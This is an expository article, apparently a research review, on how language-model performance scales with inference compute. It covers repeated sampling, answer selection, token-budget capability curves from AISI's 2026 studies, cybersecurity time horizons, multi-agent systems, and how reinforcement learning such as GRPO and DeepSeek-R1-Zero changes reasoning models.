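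*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Its best-known result is for SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in software projects. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct had a coverage of 15.9% with one attempt, 29.6% with five and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% in one attempt. If DeepSeek had had the same 15.9% chance of fixing every fault on each attempt, its coverage with five attempts would have been 58%, so its chances must have varied widely between faults.

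In an extreme case, Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt at each and 7.1% with 10,000 attempts. No model in the Pythia family solved any, and Brown's team suspected the cause was too little code in Pythia's training data.

More recent models show the same unevenness. Hariri's team collected 80 answers from the open model gpt-oss-20b, at high reasoning effort, to each of 3,600 graduate-level questions. Overall, 45% of the answers were right. The model got 341 questions right on every attempt and 650 wrong on every attempt, so coverage was 82%. If every question had been equally hard, 80 attempts would have produced a right answer to practically all of them.

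### Something has to recognise the right answer

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem, a hundred independent attempts have an 87% chance of including at least one right answer. But only about two of the hundred answers will be right, and the others don't help a user who can't tell which two. The value of extra attempts therefore depends on how the system chooses between the answers.

Selection is easiest when a program can check the answers, as a proof checker does for formal proofs and a test suite does for code. Even then, coverage may be higher than the success rate a user would get. In the 56% result on SWE-bench Lite, a fault counted as fixed if any of the 250 attempts passed the tests that the benchmark uses for scoring. A developer with weaker tests will sometimes accept a wrong fix, and this becomes more likely as the number of candidates grows.

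Without a checker, the simplest method is to sample many answers and take the most common one. People usually call this majority voting, although the winner may have well under half the votes. It works when the wrong answers differ from one another. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the right answer will nearly always be the most common in a hundred samples.

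Now suppose the right answer still comes up 30% of the time, but one particular wrong answer comes up 45% of the time. A vote among a hundred attempts picks the right answer only about 4% of the time, compared with 30% for a single attempt, and the chance falls towards zero as votes are added. Voting converges on the model's most common answer, so when that answer is wrong, using more compute to collect votes makes the result worse.

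Brown's team found a large gap of this kind on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. Over the same range, selecting answers by voting or with a reward model, a type of verifier, improved results at most from 40.5% to 41.4%. Both methods levelled off by about 100 attempts.

Models have improved a great deal since then, and selection still lags behind. In 2026, Hariri's team gave 20 model configurations 120 competition problems, with 80 attempts at each. Coverage for the median configuration went from 56% to 82%. The strongest single-attempt model in the group was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and its 80 answers show how much the method of selection matters:

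| How the final answer was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no choice | 75.6% |
| Most common of 80 answers | 78.3% |
| Answer with the highest average token log-probability, out of 80 | 65.8% |
| Any of the 80 is right (coverage) | 91.7% |

With eighty times the compute, voting added less than three points, while picking the answer whose tokens the model had rated most probable on average lost almost ten. Average token probability is an imperfect guide to correctness, and a larger pool of answers is more likely to include a wrong one that scores well on it.

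Better ways of judging answers narrow the gap between selection and coverage. On 186 newer competition problems, Hariri and colleagues had another Qwen model rate each answer without seeing the solution. Choosing answers by these ratings solved between 58% and 87% of the problems, depending on the model and effort setting that produced the answers, and fell 8 to 16 percentage points short of coverage. They released about 1.4 million of the sampled attempts, so others can try new selection methods on the same answers.

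### Short attempts cannot always replace a long one

If a problem needs a long sequence of dependent steps, sampling many short answers may not help at all. Mirtaheri and colleagues built a task to show this. The model receives a randomly ordered list of links between numbered points. The links form two separate networks, and the model must determine which of two end points connects to a given starting point. In the simplest version, each network is a single path.

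If each step of reasoning can look up the neighbours of only one point, which is a simplification of how a Transformer works, a chain that makes fewer than about half as many look-ups as the path has links is right exactly half of the time. Voting among any number of these chains is therefore no better than guessing. In a harder version of the task, with a series of forks, the number of short chains needed to match one slightly longer chain grows exponentially with the number of forks.

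Experiments with small Transformers trained on the task and with a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model showed the same pattern. Below a certain length, shortening the chains slightly meant that many more of them were needed to compensate. Mirtaheri's team designed these graphs to favour long chains, so the results don't show how many extra chains would make up for shorter ones in ordinary mathematics or programming, but they do show that the trade-off isn't the same for every task.

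In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025), Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty compared several strategies on three sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions, generating over thirty billion tokens with eight open models. No strategy was best in every case. When compute was plentiful, they recommended majority voting over many answers for every type of model. When compute was limited, the best strategy depended on the model's training. For some models it was to start several attempts and take the first to finish, and for others it was to make a single ordinary attempt.

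In an influential earlier paper, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) argued that a system should answer easy questions briefly and use more compute on hard ones, and that this could improve answers more than using a larger model. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best strategy did not depend on difficulty. The two results are compatible because Agarwal's team was choosing a method for a given compute budget, while Snell's team was deciding how large the budget for each question should be.

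### Search and tools catch mistakes earlier

Repeated sampling wastes compute because each attempt starts from the beginning, even if the last one failed only at the final step. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds with probability $0.7^{10} \approx 2.8\%$, so the model needs about 35 attempts, or 350 steps, on average. If a perfect checker inspected each step and the model redid only the failed ones, it would need about 14 steps.

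Search methods try to get some of this saving by keeping several unfinished answers, scoring them, extending the promising ones and dropping the rest. LATS, the coding scaffold from the 2023 survey, works this way. If the search drops every unfinished answer that could have led to the right one, more compute spent on the others won't find it. A few checks drop only unfinished answers that can't succeed, such as a half-finished sudoku with two fives in one row, but a learned score may also drop some that could.

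Beam search, an old method that keeps the most probable partial answers, illustrates the danger. In experiments by Agarwal's team, keeping more partial answers never helped, and for several models it steadily lowered accuracy. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), Qwen3-235B-Instruct solved 33% of the problems when beam search kept eight partial answers, and 83% by voting over eight separate answers, with a similar number of tokens. The exam had only 30 problems, but a difference of 15 is unlikely to be luck. The result is evidence against using probability as the score, but little evidence about searches with a better way of scoring.

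Tools can provide that judge. In an agent loop, the model takes an action, reads the result and decides what to do next. A programming agent that runs its code and gets an error message learns that it has made a mistake and often where. A model reasoning without tools can also correct itself, but it can check its work only against its own text, and an early misunderstanding may affect everything it writes afterwards. Each of the 250 attempts in Brown's software experiment was a full agent run, in which the model navigated and edited the project's files over many turns, so the jump to 56% shows what repeated sampling adds to an agent loop.

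### Several agents can divide the work

Some systems run several copies of a model at once. In xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, all the copies work on the same task, which is close to repeated sampling. In Anthropic's Claude Research, a lead agent splits a question into parts and hands them to other agents, which search for information separately and report back.

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) reports Anthropic's figures for this system. The system scored 90.2% higher than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal research test and cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%. It used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent, and 15 times as many as an ordinary chat. The test is private, and some of the improvement must come from the extra tokens. Epoch AI argues that a single agent couldn't have used those tokens as effectively, because models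 handle very long contexts poorly.

Splitting the work among several agents also avoids some of the extra computation that long chains require. One agent doing five subtasks of 10,000 tokens each in a row has to carry 40,000 tokens of earlier work into the last one. Since the computation spent looking back at earlier tokens grows with the square of the length, five separate agents would need about a fifth as much of it, ignoring the instructions that each has to read.

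These benefits depend on the task. Research questions often split into mostly independent parts, but two agents editing the same code can undo each other's changes. In 2025, developers dealt with this mainly by writing fixed roles into the prompts, and Anthropic's prompt also specified how many agents to start. Epoch AI expected developers to train models to divide and coordinate work on their own. It left open what share of tasks can be split cleanly, but guessed that most economically valuable ones can.

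### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Reasoning can combine facts that a model already has, but it can't supply a missing one. If the model didn't learn the date of an obscure treaty in training, ten thousand more tokens of reasoning are unlikely to produce it, but one web search might. Consistent with this, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer reasoning did not reliably help on questions that depend on knowledge, and sometimes hurt.

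Longer reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer when it would otherwise have got the right one. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, a pattern they call inverse scaling. In one task, the prompt begins "You have an apple and an orange", adds one to five irrelevant statements containing numbers, such as probabilities, and then asks how many fruits you have, which is always two.

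Researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. First, they asked models for a set amount, from none to several thousand tokens. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. Second, they set no length, collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones. On questions containing five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. The first method gives better evidence that length itself does harm, since in the second a model may write more because it's already confused.

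The models' written reasoning suggests how this happens. They picked up on the irrelevant numbers, considered the simple answer, then went back to the numbers and tried to use everything in the prompt. That habit helps with exam questions, where every detail usually matters. OpenAI's o3 was steadier on this task, and its accuracy rose with requested reasoning effort when the distractions were Python code instead of numbers. Gema and colleagues also asked models to predict students' grades from details about them. With more reasoning, several models shifted from relying on sensible assumptions to relying on misleading details, but a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

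The researchers built these tasks to expose the problem, and found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. The models date from 2025, so the exact figures probably don't apply to current models. The results show that more reasoning isn't always safer, even on very easy questions.

On ordinary exam problems, the effect of length varies with the model. Agarwal's team divided the problems into easier and harder halves and compared short and long answers in each. DeepSeek-R1's short answers were right more often than its long ones in both halves, 95% to 72% on the easier problems and 61% to 48% on the harder ones. Qwen3-32B's short answers were also better on the easier problems, but on the harder ones its long answers were right 45% of the time and its short ones 22%. The team attributed the difference between the models to their developers' RL methods. The comparison has the same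 weakness as the second fruit experiment, because models tend to write more when they have trouble with a problem.

A long chain can also reach the token limit before it is finished. In the 2026 experiments on newer competition problems, 16% of gpt-oss-20b's answers at high reasoning effort reached the limit of 81,920 tokens, compared with none at low effort.

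## How does measured performance grow with the inference budget?

When a model reaches its token limit, the evaluator records a failure, whether the model was making no progress or was one step from finishing. A score therefore depends on the token budget as well as the model, and plotting score against budget gives a capability curve. In an early public example from December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The model scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took about 172 times the compute. That is roughly five percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, but two measurements can't show whether that rate was constant.

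In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured much fuller curves.

### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models (Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. They added earlier AISI results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks, although no benchmark covers all 12 models. Each attempt at a task had a budget of between 5 million and 100 million tokens, counting both what the model read and what it wrote.

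Every model in the main experiment worked in the same simple ReAct scaffold, with a few additions that let it use so many tokens. Whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier turns with a summary written by the model. After submitting an answer, the model could revise it and submit again, up to 999 times. In half of the runs, it received only a message that its answer had been saved. In the other half, it learned whether the answer was right, and the attempt ended at the first fully correct one. To prevent endless loops, another model stopped an attempt when it judged that three or more submissions in a row were equivalent. Each model made five attempts at each task under each condition.

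For attempt $i$, let $s_i$ be the best score among its submissions and $\kappa_i$ the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. The height of the capability curve at a budget of $t$ tokens is the average over all $N$ attempts, counting only scores reached by then:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,\kappa_i \le t} s_i$$

A curve defined this way can never fall, because a right answer still counts if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. It therefore can't show when overlong reasoning hurts performance, as Gema's team found it can. In the runs without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues also tried counting only the first or last submission. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse.

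The table shows the average gain on the five main benchmarks when the budget rose from the level evaluators usually allow to this study's cap. Where published budgets vary, it starts from the highest. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
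| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

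TerminalBench scores rose almost as much per tenfold increase in budget as FrontierMath scores. McFadyen's team describes both software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, as having little room left beyond the usual budgets, but this is misleading for TerminalBench because its cap was only 1.4 times the highest usual budget. SWE-Bench Pro scores were close to flat by 16 million tokens, after rising a good deal. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a shorter account of the institute's work in this area, puts the gain between 1 million and 10 million tokens at about 25% on the two software benchmarks. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain of the five, since it rests on 12 problems and varied by about 11 points either way between models.

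### Where the curves flatten

McFadyen and colleagues counted a model's performance curve as flat if, over the last doubling of the budget, it rose at a rate of less than one point per tenfold increase in budget. On HealthBench, all six models' curves were flat within the usual 16,000 tokens. On TerminalBench, none was flat at 10 million tokens, and on AISI's 71 short cybersecurity tasks, none of the ten models tested had a flat curve at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, only Opus 4.6 was still improving at 5 million tokens.

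The results for SWE-Bench Pro had no clear pattern, which may be mostly noise. One point per tenfold increase in budget is 0.3 points per doubling, so with 500 attempts per model in each condition, two late successes are enough to lift a curve above that rate. On FrontierMath, with 60 attempts, one is enough. The result for TerminalBench is stronger because all six models' scores were still rising.

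A curve may also flatten because the model has nothing new to try. Without feedback, 94% of FrontierMath attempts and every HealthBench attempt ended because the model kept repeating its answer, long before it ran out of tokens. On TerminalBench, 34% of attempts used the whole budget. The models there could run programs and learn from the results, whereas the HealthBench setup had no tools. AISI argues that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work. McFadyen's team is more cautious about HealthBench and lists other possible causes, including a grading model that can't recognise further improvement.

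Telling the model whether its answer was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submission added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success. Programmers can often get this kind of feedback by running tests, but people asking unsolved questions in classics or chemistry usually can't, so the 25-point gain is a poor guide to ordinary use.

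### One long attempt or ten short ones

Users can also divide a budget among independent attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt at the full cap with ten attempts, each at a tenth of the cap. With ten attempts, the share of tasks solved at least once rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. It rose by about six points on TerminalBench and three on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. For this comparison, a HealthBench answer counted as solved if it scored above the median of 0.38. Like any coverage figure, these results assume there is a way to identify the successful attempt.

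Splitting the budget across several attempts helps only when each attempt has enough tokens to complete the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten attempts began to outperform a single attempt at a total of about 219,000 tokens, or 22,000 each. On SWE-Bench Pro, this took at least 23 million tokens, or 2.3 million each. Newer models generally gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all did better with one attempt of 10 million tokens than with ten of 1 million.

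HealthBench scores therefore rose a lot with new attempts but hardly at all with longer ones, so more inference compute can improve them despite the flat curve.

### Which models gain most

AISI concludes that newer models benefit disproportionately from additional compute, but the detailed results support this only on some benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each model's curve rose once it had begun to solve tasks, then calculated the rank correlation between steepness and release date. A value of 1 would mean that every newer model had a steeper curve than every older one. The correlation was 0.94 on the short cybersecurity tasks and 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but only 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro, 0.07 on Humanity's Last Exam and −0.07 on HealthBench. Most benchmarks had only six models, so the middle values are weak evidence.

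The team also looked at why newer models score higher, and separated three possible reasons:

- *Reach* is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts. At average difficulty, the newest model's reach was an estimated 63 percentage points above the oldest's on FrontierMath, 49 on the cybersecurity tasks, 25 on TerminalBench and 4 on SWE-Bench Pro.
- *Reliability* is how often a model succeeds on the tasks within its reach. It improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.
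- *Efficiency* is the number of output tokens a model needs for a task within its reach. The newest model needed about a quarter as many as the oldest on the cybersecurity tasks and two thirds as many on TerminalBench. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam there was no significant change.

Most of the progress came from newer models solving tasks that earlier models could not, and from solving tasks more reliably. A test with a small budget can miss much of this progress, because the tasks that only newer models can solve often need the most tokens. The FrontierMath estimates may be too high, since newer models may have seen some of its public problems in training. AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

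### The time horizon depends on the budget

In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have missed them. At the 50-million limit, an average run cost about \$10 and the most expensive less than \$60, so the main expense is running many tasks many times.

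A larger token budget also lengthens the measured time horizon. For cybersecurity tasks, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the 80% horizon, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. AISI had limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep them comparable over time, while warning that this understated what they could do. When it later estimated the horizon at 50 million tokens as well, the figure for the best models rose from about 2 hours to about 14.

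If the horizon $H$ grows as a power of the budget $B$, so that $H \propto B^{e}$, these two estimates fix the exponent:

$$e = \frac{\ln(14/2)}{\ln(50/2.5)} = \frac{\ln 7}{\ln 20} \approx 0.65$$

Using ten times the tokens would then multiply the horizon by about 4.5, and doubling the tokens would extend it by 57%. Another recent model's horizon in the same study rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, which gives an exponent of 0.60.

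The 14-hour estimate is weak, however. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more, few of which were timed with real people. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed all six every time even when capped at 2.5 million tokens. AISI had written earlier that success rates without that cap were too high to calculate a horizon. The later estimate comes from a penalised fit, a statistical method that keeps estimates finite when the data can't determine them, so the size of the penalty probably affects the result. If the true horizon were 10 hours, the exponent would be 0.54, and at 28 hours it would be 0.88.

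Horizons also grow faster when measured at larger budgets. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, according to AISI. The institute had earlier estimated that the horizon at the smaller budget doubled every 4.7 months. If the trend were 60% steeper, it would double every 2.9 months. Over a year, the horizon would grow about 6-fold at the first rate and 17-fold at the second. This is only an illustration, because the 60% and 4.7-month estimates cover different periods, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both did much better than the 4.7-month trend predicted. Still, a forecast that extends the low-budget trend without mentioning the budget leaves a large assumption unstated.

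### Human time and tokens

The budget matters so much for long tasks because they need more tokens. For 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI plotted the fewest tokens used in a successful run against the time a skilled person would need. Token use rose with human time in both sets, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. For example, no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network exercise that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

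Some inference scaling is less surprising than it looks because the tasks are also longer. An agent given 20 times the tokens for a task 20 times as long has the same budget per unit of work, whereas o3 used 172 times the compute on the same puzzles to score 12 points higher.

It is unclear how fast token use rises with the time a task takes a human. AISI describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, but its post does not state which quantity is raised to that power, and the technical paper was still forthcoming. The surrounding text describes compute as rising in proportion to human time, which suggests $\text{tokens} \propto \text{time}^{0.7\text{–}1.0}$. On that reading, a task that takes an hour needs 18 to 60 times as many tokens as one that takes a minute. But the post gives thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions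 for a week's, which is roughly a thousandfold increase at each step.

If $\text{time} \propto \text{tokens}^{0.7\text{–}1.0}$, an hour-long task takes 60 to 350 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. That is compatible with "thousands" and "millions" if the exponent is near 0.7 and those words are used loosely. The Last Ones suggests that token use grows more slowly than those words imply. If an hour's work takes at least a million tokens and every 60-fold increase in time takes a thousand times the tokens, 20 hours should take over 150 million, but some model did that much work with far fewer.

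Scatter in the data may explain part of the confusion. When tokens and time are imperfectly correlated, the best line for predicting tokens from time differs from the best line for predicting time from tokens. On logarithmic axes, the slopes of these lines are the exponents, and their product is the square of the correlation. With a correlation of 0.8, both exponents could be 0.8. An exponent below 1 may therefore be right for predicting either quantity from the other. Until the paper appears, it's safer not to calculate anything from the published range.

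*Think Fast* (2026) measures what models can do without writing a chain of thought. It rates task difficulty both by human time and by the fewest reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini needed. Across leading models, the time horizon grew in proportion to the token horizon raised to the power 0.85. Ten times the tokens corresponded to about 7 times the human time, and ten times the human time to about 15 times the tokens.

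These exponents measure different things. AISI's 0.65 describes how much further one model gets with a larger token budget. A model can also fail a long task for reasons that more tokens don't fix. If tokens rose exactly in proportion to human time and the token budget were the only obstacle, a 20-fold increase would have taken the horizon from 2 hours to 40 hours.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analyzes METR's data with 228 tasks and 26 models, fitting a flexible curve between difficulty and the logarithm of human time instead of assuming a straight line. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.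 A single exponent fitted across the whole range would average over that difference.

### Do models use extra tokens as well as people use extra time?

In autumn 2026, Ord asked whether a model gains as much from ten times the tokens as a person gains from ten times the time. By AISI's exponent, ten times the tokens makes a model's time horizon 4.5 times longer. For a person, the gain is tenfold by definition, because the time-horizon scale measures human time.

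The same problem affects a chart of task length against completion cost that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. As Ord describes it, the models' curves climb and then level off while the human curve keeps rising. The levelling-off is a real finding about the models, but the human curve rises steadily mostly because of the choice of axis.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) avoids this by rating solutions to open-ended problems with Elo, the system used to rank chess players by their results against one another. Agents improved quickly at first and then slowed, until continuing a long session gave worse results than spending the same tokens on independent attempts. Human contestants in past competitions improved more than in proportion to the time they spent. But the people who keep working on a contest entry are probably those still making progress, which would make the human curve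 look better than it would for a random group. The agents' slowdown doesn't depend on the human comparison, and developers can use it to decide when to start a new session.

Adding agents is another way to use more tokens. After OpenAI ran groups of over a thousand agents, Ord also asked how the abilities of large groups grow with their size. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam argues from published experiments that more agents mainly bring speed. He finds that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as agents are added and may stop altogether. These gains are far smaller, he finds, than those assumed in models of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. He acknowledges that the experimental data are thin.

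Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* is more optimistic. It describes OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous mathematics problem in a few days. It also reports that the company now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message one another. Experiments with agents that were never trained to cooperate may understate what trained ones can do. But one success with 10,000 agents doesn't establish a scaling law, because it doesn't show what 1,000 or 100 would have achieved.

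### Is there an inference scaling law?

The tests that pretraining curves partly pass are harder for inference-budget curves to pass. Some of these curves are measured over an adequate range. Those for HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam cover two or more orders of magnitude beyond the usual budgets, and the plot of tokens against human time runs from short tasks to long ones. But the published change in the cybersecurity horizon covers just over one order of magnitude.

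Nobody has yet shown that a curve fitted to low-budget runs correctly predicts scores at high budgets, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. AISI lists this as an open question it is working on. A straight line against the logarithm of tokens fits AISI's data, but it must eventually fail because the success rate can't exceed 100%. *EdgeBench* (2026) instead fits performance against the time an agent spends interacting with its environment, using a curve that is S-shaped on a logarithmic axis and so has a ceiling. An S-curve looks much like a straight line until it starts to flatten, so low-budget runs may not show where the ceiling is.

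Performance curves also changed with feedback, fresh attempts and newer models in McFadyen's experiments, which used only one scaffold. The curves depend on the domain as well. AISI noted in March that METR's results suggested performance may not keep improving at large budgets on every software task.

Finally, researchers don't agree on the axes. AISI counts total tokens, including text the model rereads, while Irregular counts turns and others count output tokens, hours or dollars. On the vertical axis, experts had timed people on only a little over a third of AISI's cybersecurity tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Many evaluators don't report the budget at all. Of 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues examined for these benchmarks, 69% gave no token limit and 93% gave no turn limit. Two published scores for the same model may therefore come from very different points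 on its curve, and readers usually can't tell.

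## What does reinforcement learning change in a pretrained model?

Developers used RL to train nearly all the models on those capability curves. A model learns from text that people wrote during pretraining, but in RL it learns from its own attempts, with almost no outside information except a score for each one. This makes it harder to tell where the improvement comes from and whether the base model already had the ability.

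### From attempts to new parameters

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a known result or a coding task with tests. One round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, often 8 or 16.
2. A checker scores each attempt, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
3. The training program compares each score with the average for that problem.
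4. It changes the parameters so that attempts with above-average scores become more probable and the others less probable.

The last step follows what researchers call the policy gradient:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for the problem, and $y_1$ to $y_G$ for the $G$ attempts. Given $x$, the model writes attempt $y_i$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which to move the parameters to increase the logarithm of this probability fastest, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the move. The advantage $A_i$ determines whether the update makes attempt $y_i$ more or less likely, and how strongly.

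In GRPO, a widely used version, the advantage is the attempt's score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so GRPO needs problems that the model gets right only some of the time. GRPO also limits how far a single update can go and penalises drift from an earlier version of the model.

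The score applies to the whole attempt, so if a chain of thought contains a bad step but ends in the right answer, training reinforces the bad step too.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Companies publish little about their largest RL runs, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes in detail how the Chinese company DeepSeek made two reasoning models from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek trained one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with RL alone, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so the 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million attempts. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.

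On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% with a majority vote over 16 answers. The model's responses also grew much longer during training, although the reward did not depend on length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent.

The starting figure of 15.6% makes the gain look bigger than it is, because base models are poor at following instructions. DeepSeek-V3, the same base model after ordinary post-training, is a fairer comparison:

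| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 42.0% | 43.2% |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% |

R1-Zero also mixed Chinese and English within one chain of thought. To make the second model, DeepSeek-R1, the company first fine-tuned the base model on readable examples, then alternated between RL and more fine-tuning. R1 scored 83.3% on IF-Eval but only 79.8% on AIME, so the additional training mostly improved on R1-Zero outside mathematics.

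R1-Zero's training took 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek puts the cost at \$202,000, excluding earlier experiments with smaller models. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) calculate in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that this was 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. That percentage matches a ratio of GPU-hours, and the ratio in FLOP may differ because chip utilization varies between phases. In either unit, reinforcement learning added a few percent to the training compute and produced an AIME score twice that of an ordinary post-trained model.

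### Better answers at the same length, or longer answers?

DeepSeek capped each attempt at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, then doubled the cap. The attempts' length and the model's performance both jumped at that point. Some of the gain from RL therefore depends on letting the model write more.

RL can raise a score in two ways. The model may answer better with the same number of tokens, or it may learn to make good use of a much longer chain of thought than a base model would write. Ord separated these effects using Epoch AI's data on Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, treating 3.6 as the model that Anthropic trained with RL to make 3.7. Sonnet 3.7's scores rise almost linearly with the logarithm of its output tokens, and Sonnet 3.6 falls slightly below that line. The vertical gap is the gain at equal length, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer chains of thought.

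| Benchmark | Gain at the same length (points) | Gain from longer chains (points) | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice competition) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longer chains used up to 30 times as many tokens.

Epoch AI estimated that the step to a reasoning model was equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, and it attributed about half of that gain to training. It measured the effect of training by comparing Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning mode off. But even with the mode off, Sonnet 3.7 wrote about twice as much as Sonnet 3.6, as Epoch AI acknowledged. On Ord's MATH line, a 30-fold increase in length adds 28 points, or nearly 6 points per doubling, so the extra length alone would add about as much as his whole fixed-length gain. Ord's smaller figure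 for training therefore seems closer to the truth for these models.

Ord's split covers only one pair of models from one company, and Anthropic may have changed more than the RL between them, in which case the fixed-length gain from RL is even smaller. Replacing the straight line with an S-curve did not change his conclusion. The gain from longer chains also depends on RL, which taught Sonnet 3.7 to use the extra tokens productively. The data don't show how Sonnet 3.6 would have done with 30 times the tokens. The split is more useful for understanding cost, because the developer pays for the fixed-length gain once, during training, while longer chains add to the cost of every answer.

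### Was the ability already there?

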